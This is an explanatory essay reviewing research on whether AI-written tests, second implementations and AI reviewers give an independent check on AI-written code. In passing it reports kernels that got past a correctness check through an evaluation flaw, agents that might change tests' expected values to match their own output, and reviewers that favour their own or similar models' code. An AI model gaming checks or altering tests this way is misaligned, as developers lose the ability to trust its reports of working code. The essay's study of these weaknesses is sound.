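The study also treated every function as correct, so it doesn't show how many faults in AI-written code the tests would miss. That depends on whether models neglect the same inputs when writing programs as when writing tests, which is the covariance condition from Littlewood and Miller's model. I think a model that leaves refunds out of its tests is likely to have left them out of its program too. The contest programs that Nogueira and colleagues examined offer some support for this, because their failures overlapped more on edge cases than on ordinary tests.

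### Does it matter who wrote the faulty program?

Konstantinou and colleagues varied what the tester could see. Their results don't show whether a model is worse at testing its own programs than programs written by others, and the paper is unclear about whether each model tested its own faulty programs or a common set.

Faulty code misleads models even when people wrote it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had eleven models write tests for 318 faulty methods (functions that belong to a class) from Defects4J. This is a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, with the faulty and corrected code for each bug.

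One of the methods compares two pieces of text and should return "equal" whenever the characters are the same, even if the texts are stored in different kinds of Java object. The faulty version returns "not equal" when one is a `String` and the other a `StringBuilder`. A model shown this version wrote a test asserting that "abc" and "abc" are different.

Zhao and colleagues call a test *misguided* if it passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. Of the tests that models wrote from the faulty code, 3.8% were misguided and 3.0% detected the bug, compared with 0.5% and 8.5% of those written from the corrected code. Developers don't have the corrected code when they need the tests, but the comparison shows how much a fault in the code worsens the tests.

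Most tests were neither misguided nor effective. Of those that passed on the faulty code, 94% also passed on the corrected code, as a test of a €30 order would pass on either version of the delivery-fee function. Zhao and colleagues therefore criticise Huang and colleagues for counting every test that passes on faulty code as a sign that the model was misled.

They also looked for the effect in the probabilities that language models assign to text. Three open models assigned probabilities to tests written by other companies' models, once following the faulty code and once following the corrected code. All three assigned misguided tests a higher probability after the faulty code. With DeepSeek-V3, the average natural logarithm of the probability per token was −1.21 after the faulty code and −1.31 after the corrected code. Over a test of 100 tokens, that difference makes the whole test about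 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as probable after the faulty code.

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues had a model read the faulty method and describe what it was meant to do. The model then wrote tests from this description, without the code. They compared this with three alternatives. In every case the model also had the method's name, its inputs and the surrounding class:

| Additional information for the tester | Tests that detect the bug | Misguided tests | Methods with a test that detects the bug, of 318 | Methods with a misguided test, of 318 |
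|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.0% | 3.8% | 45 | 62 |
| Faulty code and description | 3.2% | 3.8% | 52 | 61 |
| Neither | 2.5% | 1.6% | 55 | 29 |
| Description only | 4.5% | 2.7% | 73 | 48 |

Surprisingly, models that could not see the method's code found bugs in more methods than models that could (third row). Giving models the description helped further, but mainly when it replaced the code. The description still led to misguided tests for 48 methods, since a description derived from faulty code can contain the same fault. The best approach detected the bug in only 23% of the methods.

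Models that wrote a larger share of effective tests from corrected code also tended to write a larger share of misguided tests from faulty code (correlation 0.72). Misguided tests were more common among models that reason before answering (4.6%) than among those that don't (2.9%). One explanation is that a model that traces code accurately will reproduce whatever the code does, right or wrong. Huang and colleagues, who tested older models, had found no strong relation between coding ability and being misled.

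Seeing faulty code is therefore enough to mislead a tester that had no part in writing it. Huang and colleagues' data seem to suggest that a model is misled less when the faulty code is its own. When a model was shown a faulty program instead of a correct one, the share of its tests that were correct fell by 17.1 percentage points for programs from elsewhere and by 8.5 points for the model's own programs.

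The results behind this average vary widely. Claude 3 Haiku was misled more by its own programs than by someone else's on all three collections of tasks. On HumanEval, GPT-4 wrote slightly better tests when given someone else's faulty program than when given a correct one, but a fault in its own program lowered the share of correct tests by 16 points. Some of these figures may be based on few tasks, because the comparison requires tasks for which a model has written both a correct and a faulty program.

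A small drop also doesn't mean a model is good at finding its own faults. Suppose a model always reads "€50 or more" as "more than €50". Its tests will have the wrong expected value for €50 even if it sees only the owner's sentence. Seeing its own faulty function can't make those tests any worse, so the measured drop is zero and the tests miss the fault at €50. A different fault in someone else's function could still mislead the model and cause a large drop, so it can be misled less by its own code and still repeat its own mistakes in its tests.

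*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) varied the model used to improve a set of tests. Claude Sonnet 5 first wrote tests for existing Python modules. Software then introduced small faults into each module, one at a time, and recorded which ones the tests missed. A critic, either Claude Sonnet 5 again or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, received the list of missed faults and wrote more tests to catch them.

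In the first analysis, the OpenAI critic caught 217 faults that the Claude critic missed, and missed none that the Claude critic caught. But the experiment's software had cut off replies at 16,000 tokens, which truncated Claude's replies but not GPT-5.6 Terra's shorter ones. After Otterson corrected this, the OpenAI critic's advantage shrank to five faults in a single module, which was not statistically significant.

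In a second experiment, both critics started from identical sets of tests, in twenty runs over four modules. The Claude critic caught an average of 78% of the faults those tests missed. The OpenAI critic caught 17.8 percentage points more, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 34.7. Part of the gap comes from one run in which the Claude critic caught at most one of 40 faults. Without that run, the gap would be about 13 points, most of it from a single module. In that module, the starting tests always missed ten faults, some involving numerical tolerances. The Claude critic caught five of the ten in every run, while the OpenAI critic caught all ten in four of five runs.

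In that module, a model seems to have repeated its own omissions, but it is only one module. Otterson, the paper's sole author, had an AI assistant draft it and presents the result as a pilot comparison of two specific setups, partly because replies still sometimes exceeded the length limit. The experiment did not vary who wrote the modules, so it can't show whether a model is worse at testing its own code than code written by others.

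Separating the causes would take an experiment in which every model tests every model's programs. Suppose models A and B write programs for the same tasks and then write tests from the descriptions alone, with these results:

| Tests by | Faults detected in A's programs | Faults detected in B's programs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25% | 40% |
| Model B | 35% | 30% |

Model A does 15 points worse on its own programs than on model B's, and B does 5 points worse on its own than on A's. The average, 10 points, estimates how much worse a model does when it tests its own programs. A difference in overall testing skill doesn't distort this estimate, because each model's score is compared only with its own score on the other model's programs. If B's faults are easier to find by the same amount for both models, A's gap grows and B's shrinks equally, so the average stays the same. Repeating the experiment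 with the code in view would show how much shared context adds to the gap.

None of these studies did this. They give good evidence that seeing faulty code makes tests worse, but they don't show how much of the rest is due to the same model writing both the code and the tests.

### When the tests decide which program survives

A coding agent usually runs its tests and revises the program until they pass. Every program it delivers has then passed, so the developer needs to know how many of the passing programs are faulty. Let f be the share of programs that are faulty before testing and d the share of faulty programs that the tests detect. If the tests never reject a correct program, Bayes' rule gives

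P(faulty | pass) = f(1 − d) / (f(1 − d) + 1 − f)

Suppose that 30% of programs are faulty. With the detection rates from the two experiments, and one much higher rate for comparison, the result is:

| Faulty programs detected | Faulty programs among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 14% (hard faults, same conversation) | 27% |
| 25% (hard faults, description only) | 24% |
| 69% (random faults, description only) | 12% |
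| 95% (hypothetical) | 2% |

In the first two rows, a pass hardly changes the developer's estimate. Hiding the code from the tester is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but on hard faults it lowers the share of faulty programs only from 27% to 24%. Both figures are illustrations, since a real mix of faults would include easier ones.

More attempts don't help. At a detection rate of 25%, if the agent discards each program that fails and writes a new one until one passes, 24% of the programs it delivers will still be faulty, assuming every attempt is equally likely to be faulty.

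In practice, some tasks are harder for both the author and the tester. Suppose that on three quarters of tasks, 10% of programs are faulty and the tests detect 80% of them, while on the remaining quarter, 90% are faulty and the tests detect 5%. Overall, 30% of programs are faulty and the tests detect about 24% of those. After the agent has rewritten every program until it passes, 24% of programs are still faulty, and 93% of these faults are on the hard tasks. A second set of tests with the same detection rates would find only 10% of the remaining faults, because the rewriting has already removed most of the faults that such tests are likely to find.

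### When the test is wrong

The calculation assumes that tests never reject a correct program, but AI-written tests often do. In Huang and colleagues' study, when models worked from the description alone, every test was correct for only 48% of tasks. Models from 2026 probably do better. In Shi and colleagues' study, about 4% of test sets failed because an expected value didn't match the function's output. But those models could see the function, which the researchers assumed was correct, so copying its behaviour counted as success.

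An agent that trusts a wrong test can turn a correct program into a faulty one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs are faulty, the tests detect 75 of them, and the agent repairs all 75, leaving 225 faulty programs. If the tests also reject 50 correct programs, and the agent changes those programs until they return the wrong expected values, the number of faulty programs rises to 275. All 1,000 programs now pass their tests, but only 25 fewer are faulty than at the start, instead of 75 fewer.

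This is more likely to happen on easy tasks, where most test failures are false alarms. Suppose the tests reject half of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones. If 90% of 1,000 programs are correct, the tests will reject 180 correct programs and 50 faulty ones, so 78% of the failures are false alarms. If only 40% of the programs are correct, 21% of the failures are false alarms.

*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that models struggled with basic problems when they corrected their programs using the results of their own tests. The paper attributes inconsistent results across levels of difficulty to bias from the tests. Giving the model the intermediate values that its program computed while running worked better on both basic and contest problems. These values come from running the program and don't depend on anyone's idea of the right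 answer, although the model still has to judge whether they make sense.

Agents can also write the tests before the program. The tester then can't see the program, but if both steps take place in one conversation, a wrong expected value in a test can influence the program. Konstantinou and colleagues avoided this by writing tests in a separate session. However, *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) reports that adding three tests to a task description can improve the resulting programs, and treats this benefit as separate from that of choosing tests that detect more faults. But if a program was written to satisfy certain tests, passing them is weaker evidence that it is correct on other inputs.

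Tests can miss faults even when every expected value is right. The contest programs that Nogueira and colleagues kept and the launch interceptor programs written by coding agents had all passed a first round of tests, with expected values that came from outside the models. About a third of the contest programs and nearly half of the launch interceptor programs later failed on inputs that the first tests hadn't tried. An agent that relies on its own tests faces both this problem and the problem of wrong expected values.

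### Training the coder and the tester together

A company could go further and train a coding model and a testing model together. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Choosing the reward is difficult here. If both models are rewarded whenever the program passes the tests, they earn as much for agreeing on the wrong rule, "more than €50", as for agreeing on the right one. If the tester is instead rewarded whenever the program fails, it can earn the reward by writing wrong expected values.

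A better reward uses information from outside the pair. The trainer could count a test as successful only if a program known to be correct passes it and one known to be faulty fails it, which is how Konstantinou and colleagues define detection. This requires tasks that already have a correct program.

Even with that reward, the tester's measured detection rate may be a poor guide to how many of the coder's remaining faults it detects. Suppose the coder starts with 100 faulty programs and the tester misses 30 of them. Training against these tests teaches the coder to avoid 50 of the 70 faults that the tester can detect, but none of the other 30. The coder now produces only 50 faulty programs, and the tester still misses 30. Its miss rate has risen from 30% to 60%, even though it would do as well as before on the original faults. The company would notice this only if it measured the tester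 again on faulty programs from the newly trained coder.

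## Can a second implementation serve as the check?

A test needs an expected value, and AI models often get expected values wrong. Developers can avoid specifying expected values by running two programs on the same inputs and investigating only the cases where their outputs differ. This is called *differential testing*. Engineers in the 1980s called it comparison or back-to-back testing, and used it because working out the right outputs by hand was slow and expensive. As Knight and Leveson describe the argument for it, two separately written programs are unlikely to contain identical faults, so a team can run many test cases and accept every output on which the programs agree.

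Susan Brilliant and Knight reviewed the early uses in a 1987 report to NASA. One team compared two reactor-protection programs after finishing all other validation and still found 18 errors, about 14% of all those detected in the project. The developers of the Airbus A310's slat and flap software did not test its individual modules, because they considered each version the most stringent test of the other. Sperry's engineers worried about faults common to both versions of a flight-control system, so they made comparison only one part of the validation.

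### What a comparison cannot show

Suppose two programs calculate the delivery fee for a €50 order, which should be €0. There are four kinds of result:

| Program A | Program B | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | no |
| €5 | €0 | yes |
| €5 | €2 | yes |
| €5 | €5 | no |

The developer can't tell the last row from the first because the two outputs match in both. If the functions can return only €0 or €5, the third row never occurs, because two wrong answers are always the same. Comparing programs with yes-or-no outputs therefore misses every case where both are wrong. Programs with many possible outputs are more likely to be wrong in different ways, which a comparison can detect.

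Brilliant and Knight calculated how much shared wrong outputs delay the discovery of a fault when two programs are compared. For a fault in program A, the *overlap ratio* r is the share of the resulting failures on which program B gives the same wrong output. If the fault makes A fail on a random test with probability p, a tester with a perfect oracle needs 1/p tests on average to find it. A comparison reveals only the failures that B does not share, so it takes 1/((1 − r)p) tests on average, as long as B stays unchanged.

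But B may change. Suppose its matching fault causes as many visible failures as A's. The first disagreement then takes 1/(2(1 − r)p) tests on average and is equally likely to reveal either fault. If it reveals B's, the developer corrects B. All of A's failures are then visible, and finding the fault in A takes another 1/p tests. The average is

1/(2(1 − r)p) + ½ × 1/p = (2 − r)/(2(1 − r)p)

Compared with a perfect oracle, the search takes longer by these factors:

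| Overlap ratio r | B's fault equally visible | B's fault never visible on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 25.5 | 50 |
| 1 | never found | never found |

Running tests takes little compute, so a factor of two or even ten may not matter. Brilliant and Knight at first thought the method was dangerous for critical software, but concluded that it is almost as good as a perfect oracle unless r is very close to 1. In the launch interceptor experiment, pairs of faults that always caused identical failures were very rare. More often, both faults caused failures on some inputs and only one did on others.

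The launch interceptor programs written by coding agents are a worse case for the method. Sixteen of them failed on the same 419 inputs and on no others. The circle conditions they got wrong are either true or false, so the wrong outputs were presumably the same too. For any two of these programs, r would then be 1, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the fault, however many tests were run.

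### What remains after the disagreements are gone

Comparison finds the faults that the programs don't share, so the faults that remain are increasingly the shared ones. As an invented example, suppose each of two programs has 40 faults of its own, and both have the same 10 further faults, which always produce identical outputs. There are 90 different faults in all:

| Faults corrected | Faults left | Faults a comparison can reveal | Share |
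|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | 89% |
| 40 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 80 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

At the end, the programs agree on every input and each still has ten faults. Brilliant and Knight made this point against an earlier analysis, which assumed that two versions are always more likely to disagree than to fail identically. They accepted that this is probably true when testing begins, but noted that it becomes less likely with every correction.

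The example assumes that the developer finds out which program is wrong. A coding agent might instead treat program B as the reference and edit A until the outputs match. This removes the 40 faults found only in A but copies in the 40 found only in B. Program A still has 50 faults, and comparing it with B can no longer reveal any of them.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers what this means for a system that runs both versions. In the worst case, the two versions give the same wrong output whenever both fail. Suppose each program fails on 0.31% of inputs and both fail on 0.09%. Comparing them on every input and fixing the faults this reveals would leave both failing on the same 0.09% of inputs. That would cut each program's failures by more than two thirds, which helps a developer who wants one good program. But if the developer plans to run both programs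 and stop the system when they disagree, the rate of undetected errors would still be 0.09%, the same as before the comparison.

### When many programs agree

With AI models, a developer can compare dozens of programs instead of two. *CodeT* (2022) introduced a method in which a model writes many programs and many tests for the same problem. The method runs every program on every test, groups the programs that pass the same tests, and picks a program from the highest-scoring group. A group's score rises with the number of programs in it and the number of tests they pass.

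Suppose a model writes ten delivery-fee functions, six of which wrongly charge for a €50 order. It also writes ten tests, of which five avoid the boundary, three require a €5 fee for a €50 order, and two require no fee. Each faulty function passes eight tests, and each correct one passes seven. If a group's score is the number of functions in it multiplied by the number of tests each passes, the faulty group scores 48 and the correct group 28. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) ran CodeT with up to 500 tests per problem, but the faulty group would still score higher with 500 tests in the same proportions.

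CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs are usually diverse, so they seldom agree by chance. Later methods keep the second assumption. *UCoder* (2025) treats the largest group of programs that behave alike as correct, on the grounds that correct programs all behave the same way while wrong ones can differ in many ways. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses agreement between programs and tests to discard invalid tests. In the delivery-fee example, this could discard the two correct tests.

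Independent sampling doesn't make wrong programs diverse, because separate samples from one model can still favour the same mistake. What matters is how the model's errors are distributed. Let c be the probability that a program is correct, and let e₁, e₂ and so on be the probabilities of the different wrong behaviours. If two independently sampled programs behave alike, then

P(correct | they agree) = c² / (c² + e₁² + e₂² + …)

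The result depends heavily on whether the errors are scattered or concentrated:

| Programs that are correct | Wrong programs | Probability of being correct after two agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 wrong behaviours at 1% each | 98% |
| 20% | 80 wrong behaviours at 1% each | 83% |
| 50% | one at 40%, ten at 1% each | 61% |
| 7% | one at 23%, seventy at 1% each | 8% |

In the second row, the model is usually wrong, but agreement is still good evidence because its errors are scattered. In the last row, agreement provides almost no evidence. The first two figures in that row come from *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on a real contest problem. The task was to replace the question marks in a text so that the characters of a second text appeared within it in order. The most common wrong program failed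 to advance through the second text, and it appeared more than three times as often as a correct one, so sampling more programs would only have made the wrong choice more certain.

Dai and colleagues tested how scattered such errors are with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 30 programs for each of about 200 contest problems. They calculated a score that is 1 if the wrong programs are spread evenly over the different wrong behaviours and approaches 0 if one behaviour dominates. The three models scored 0.65, 0.57 and 0.40. In 52% of cases, the largest group of matching programs was wrong. Among cases with at least one correct program, a wrong group was larger than any correct group in 12%. These figures imply that no program was correct in about 45% of all cases and that a correct program was outvoted in about 7%, so picking the most common answer failed mainly because every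 program was wrong.

### What disagreement proves

If each input has only one right output, a disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a bound. Suppose a randomly chosen program is wrong on a random input with probability E. Two programs can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, and the probability of that is at most 2E, so

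P(they disagree) ≤ 2E

If two programs disagree on 10% of inputs, their average error rate must be at least 5%. But a low disagreement rate doesn't imply a low error rate, since both programs could give the same wrong answer on every input.

Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each problem in two public collections, MBPP and HumanEval, and compared the programs' outputs on 1,000 generated inputs per problem. Among problems where reference programs revealed an error, the models' programs disagreed on 69% for MBPP and 66% for HumanEval. When the programs agreed, their outputs were still wrong 19% of the time on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all problems. Some of these errors may come from vague descriptions that the models read one way and the reference program's author read another, which would look the same as a shared misreading.

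Adding more programs helped, but with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs revealed 40% of the problems with errors, ten revealed 72%, and fifty revealed 81%. Raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 added only about six percentage points.

Disagreement was much better for ranking models. Ranking the 16 models by how often each model's own programs disagreed with one another gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness (correlations of 0.92 and 0.94). A buyer could therefore use the disagreement rate to choose between models, but it would not show whether a particular program is right when all the model's programs agree.

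The guarantee also fails if a problem has several right answers. Two correct programs can return different shortest routes between the same two towns. To compare their outputs, a developer has to check that both routes are valid and equally long, which means stating part of the specification after all.

### Making the second program less like the first

Different-looking code is poor evidence that two programs will fail on different inputs. *More Programs or More Rolls?* (2026) compared programs that use a language model to answer questions by writing database queries. How different two programs' code looked had practically no correlation with how often only one of them was right (−0.01 over 91 pairs). In 21 of the 66 pairs where a model had written both programs, the two programs got exactly the same tasks right and wrong. The descriptions of six of twelve programs included a retrieval or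 self-checking step that the code did not contain.

The second answer can also come from a different process. *DuET* (2026) predicts a test's expected value both by running a generated program and by having a language model work through pseudocode (an informal outline of the steps) without running anything. The program may contain a coding mistake, while the model may make a different kind of mistake in tracing the steps. Both methods still start with the model's reading of the description, so both can be wrong about a €50 order.

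Dai and colleagues change the problem. If the original task is to turn a record into text, the model might also write a program that turns the text back into a record, and the software checks that each program reverses the other. The second program needs a different algorithm, so the two are less likely to contain matching mistakes. When two such programs matched, the original program was correct about 16 percentage points more often than with the best alternative method. Translating the problem into Chinese and comparing the resulting programs helped very little.

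The method used almost five times as many tokens as picking the most common program. About 17% of its failures still came from correlated mistakes, often because the model solved the reversed problem by calling its solution to the original one. The method would also do little for the delivery-fee function, because the reversed question, "which order totals have free delivery?", still depends on what "€50 or more" means.

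### Why compilers are different

The strongest evidence for differential testing comes from C compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and settings, ran the results and compared the checksums. If the checksums differed, the researchers took the majority value as correct.

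Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning. But as far as they knew, no two unrelated compilers had ever produced the same wrong checksum for a Csmith program. They could not have noticed a mistake common to all the compilers, but if two compilers had often made the same mistake, some of those cases would have shown up as disagreements with the other compilers. When Ron and colleagues designed Galápagos, they also assumed that different compilers are unlikely to share such a bug, but they did not measure this.

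Csmith's design explains part of this result. The C standard leaves the outcome of some operations open, and Csmith avoids programs whose results depend on those operations. This excludes many cases where two compiler writers could reasonably read the standard differently. A checksum also has billions of possible values, so two unrelated faults will hardly ever produce the same wrong value, though a shared misreading of the standard still could.

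The compilers' histories probably explain much of the rest. For decades, people have compiled the same software with different compilers and complained when the results differed, and the standards committee has clarified the language, so there has been time to find most shared misreadings of ordinary C. Many of the remaining faults are in the optimisers, which rewrite a program to make it faster. Each compiler has its own optimiser, and a program that exposes a fault in one need not be difficult for another. This matches the case in Littlewood and Miller's model where different inputs are difficult for the two methods.

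Nobody has yet depended on or complained about two programs that a model has just written from one specification, so their misreadings of the specification are still there. Two releases of the same compiler are also a weaker comparison than two unrelated compilers, because a fault in their shared code produces the same wrong answer in both.

### A graphics kernel and its reference

AI models now often write *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors and do the heavy arithmetic in machine learning. A fast kernel is complicated, but a slow version of the same calculation may take one line, so developers use the slow version as the reference. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 250 such tasks, originally ran both on five sets of random inputs of a fixed shape. It accepted an output if

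|kernel − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|

Some tolerance is necessary because, with rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

Suppose a kernel averages each row of a table, processing the columns in blocks of 128 for speed. If the last block is incomplete, the kernel wrongly skips it and averages only the columns before it. The choice of test inputs can hide this fault in three ways.

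If the test table has 1,024 columns, there are exactly eight blocks and the kernel's output is correct, so every random table of this shape will pass. With 1,000 columns, the kernel uses 896 and ignores the other 104.

Even then, the values may hide the fault. If they are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average of the first 896 columns is close to the average of all 1,000. The typical difference is

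√(1/12) × √(1/896 − 1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The tolerance allows a difference of about 0.015, nearly five times as much. Five random tables with 1,024 rows each would expose the fault less than 1% of the time. But if a user's table has values around 0.5 in the first 896 columns and 10 in the rest, the true average is about 1.49 and the kernel returns 0.5.

A tolerance a hundred times stricter would expose the fault on the random table, but it could also reject a correct kernel that stores its results in 16 bits. Rounding alone can change a value just above 0.5 by 0.00024, and the stricter tolerance would allow only 0.00015. A better remedy is to choose values that make the fault obvious. If every column contains 0 except the last, which contains 1,000, the right average is 1 and the kernel returns 0, an error that exceeds either tolerance.

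A loose tolerance can accept a kernel that always returns zero if every correct output lies between −0.01 and 0.01. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, removed tasks with outputs in this range from KernelBench before using it in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). The software that runs the comparison can also have bugs. Sakana AI acknowledged in 2025 that some kernels written by its AI CUDA Engineer had avoided the correctness check through a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory.

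KernelBench supplies the reference with the task. If the model writes both the kernel and the reference, comparing them can still catch a fault like the missing block, because a one-line average doesn't divide the columns into blocks and so can't skip one. But if the specification says to leave missing values out of the average and the model counts them as zeros in both programs, the outputs will match for every shape, set of values and tolerance. The model may also choose the test shapes, and if it wrote the kernel around blocks of 128, it may pick only multiples of 128.

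### References from outside the project

Some large AI-written projects have avoided this problem because a trusted program or test suite already existed. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how sixteen Claude agents wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. When they used it to build the Linux kernel, they couldn't tell from a failure which of the kernel's thousands of source files the compiler had mistranslated.

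Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as the reference. His test software compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in the files compiled by the new compiler. If it didn't, the agents could move some of those files to GCC and try again. If one of 1,000 files is at fault, repeatedly halving the set of possible files finds it in about ten builds.

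GCC was developed independently of the agents' reading of the C standard, so it is unlikely to share a misreading they introduce. However, this comparison is less strict than Csmith's because it tests only whether the finished system works. It can miss a mistranslation that doesn't stop Linux from running.

The 2026 port of Bun, a JavaScript runtime, from Zig to Rust relied on Bun's existing test suite. Those tests were written for the Zig version, so their expected values could not have been copied from faults in the new Rust code. They could contain faults from the old version, but a port is largely meant to reproduce the old behaviour, and users' programs may depend on its quirks. The tests remain independent of the new code only as long as the agents can't change the expected values to match their own output.

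A test suite covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. When developers port a program, they can also run the old and new versions side by side, which gives them an expected output for any input the old version accepts. This doesn't work for features the old version never had. If the shop decides to charge for delivery by weight, neither its old function nor its records show what a 3 kg parcel should cost. If a model writes a reference implementation of the new rule, it is based on the same sentence describing the rule as the program it is supposed to check.

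## Can an AI reviewer or a formal proof serve as an independent check?

A reviewer only has to notice that something is wrong, while a reference implementation has to produce the right output. So developers often ask a second AI model to review code before accepting it. This model usually receives the requirement and the code, and returns a verdict with a list of possible faults. Some reviewers can also open the rest of the project and run tests.

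The wording of the request affects an AI reviewer's verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. They asked for a yes-or-no verdict alone, a verdict with a reason, or a verdict with a reason and a corrected program. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when asked to explain their verdict and propose a fix, perhaps because asking for a fix implies that the program is faulty.

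### Favouritism and shared misunderstanding

A model may approve its own faulty code for two reasons. It may favour its own output or output that resembles it, which researchers call *self-preference*, or it may repeat the misunderstanding that produced the fault. A reviewer that reads "€50 or more" as "more than €50" will approve `total > 50` and reject the correct `total >= 50`, whoever wrote them. Hiding who wrote the code may reduce self-preference, but it won't correct the misreading.

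Favouritism is hard to measure because a model that rates its own programs highly may have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's ratings of its own answers with trusted ratings of the same answers. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) does something similar for code. It counts each approval as 1 and each rejection as 0, subtracts 1 if the program passes its tests, and averages the results. If 70 of a model's 100 programs pass and the model approves 80, its bias is +0.10. The bias can be zero even when verdicts are wrong, since a reviewer could approve ten faulty programs and reject ten correct ones. A positive bias towards a model's own code also doesn't prove favouritism, because the model may have misread the task when writing the code and repeated the mistake when reviewing it.

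Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, separated the two by keeping the code the same and changing only where it appeared. Models rated the correctness of patches (proposed changes to an existing program) from 0 to 10, either in a new session where the user supplied the patch or in the conversation where the model had written it. A fixed misunderstanding can't explain a difference between the ratings, because the same model judges the same patch both times.

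When one patch that passed its tests and one that failed were picked at random, the passing patch had the higher rating 99% of the time if the model rated patches in a new session, 92% if it did so in the original conversation, and 89% if it rated each patch in the same reply that contained it. Compared with the new session, ratings rose most for faulty patches. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself, and longer reasoning did not consistently help. The effect was strongest when the model had just written the code itself, so a developer who tests a reviewer on ready-made examples may overestimate how well it will review its own work.

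Starting a new session is an easy remedy for this kind of favouritism, though the 99% also suggests that most of the faulty patches were easy to recognise.

### Do models approve the mistakes of similar models?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They first needed a measure of resemblance that does not rise merely because both models are accurate. Their measure, CAPA, is

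κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models answer shares a₁ and a₂ of the questions correctly and each question has n options, then

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

The first term is the probability that both models are right, and the second is the probability that both happen to choose the same wrong option. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that choose different options by narrow margins still count as similar.

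Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right and miss ten of the same questions. Chance agreement is 0.653. If they choose the same wrong option on all ten, they agree on 80 questions and κ is 0.42. If they choose different wrong options on all ten, they agree on 70 and κ is 0.13. An older measure, which counts any two wrong answers as agreement, gives 0.38 in both cases. The distinction matters for code review because a reviewer that misreads the requirement differently from the author will probably still object to the code.

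Goel and colleagues had nine open models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

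The researchers compare this to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves, but it could also arise without favouritism. A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it knows, so it will approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. If that is the main cause, a judge from another company helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their questions were not about code, but a code reviewer with no tests or reference program also has to rely on what it knows.

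### Should a different model review the code?

In Python 2, `5/2` is 2, but in Python 3 it is 2.5. A model that updates an old program and leaves the division sign alone may therefore change the result without causing an error message. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) had eleven models update 60 short Python 2 functions, a third of which contained traps like this. They then asked each model, in a separate request that did not mention who had written the code, whether the new version behaved like the old one.

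On the functions with such traps, the models changed the behaviour in 262 cases and approved 83 of those changes (32%). Three models accounted for 70 of the 83, and one of them approved all 25 of its own errors. In one review, that model correctly stated that the two versions of Python divide differently, but concluded that the behaviour was the same because the division sign was the same. Six models approved none of their errors, but a model that rejected everything would have the same result.

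Reddy and colleagues did not have models review each other's code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, did, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the first program but could not run it, and had to submit a final version, either unchanged or rewritten:

| Author | Reviewer | Faulty programs corrected | Correct programs broken | Final pass rate |
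|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

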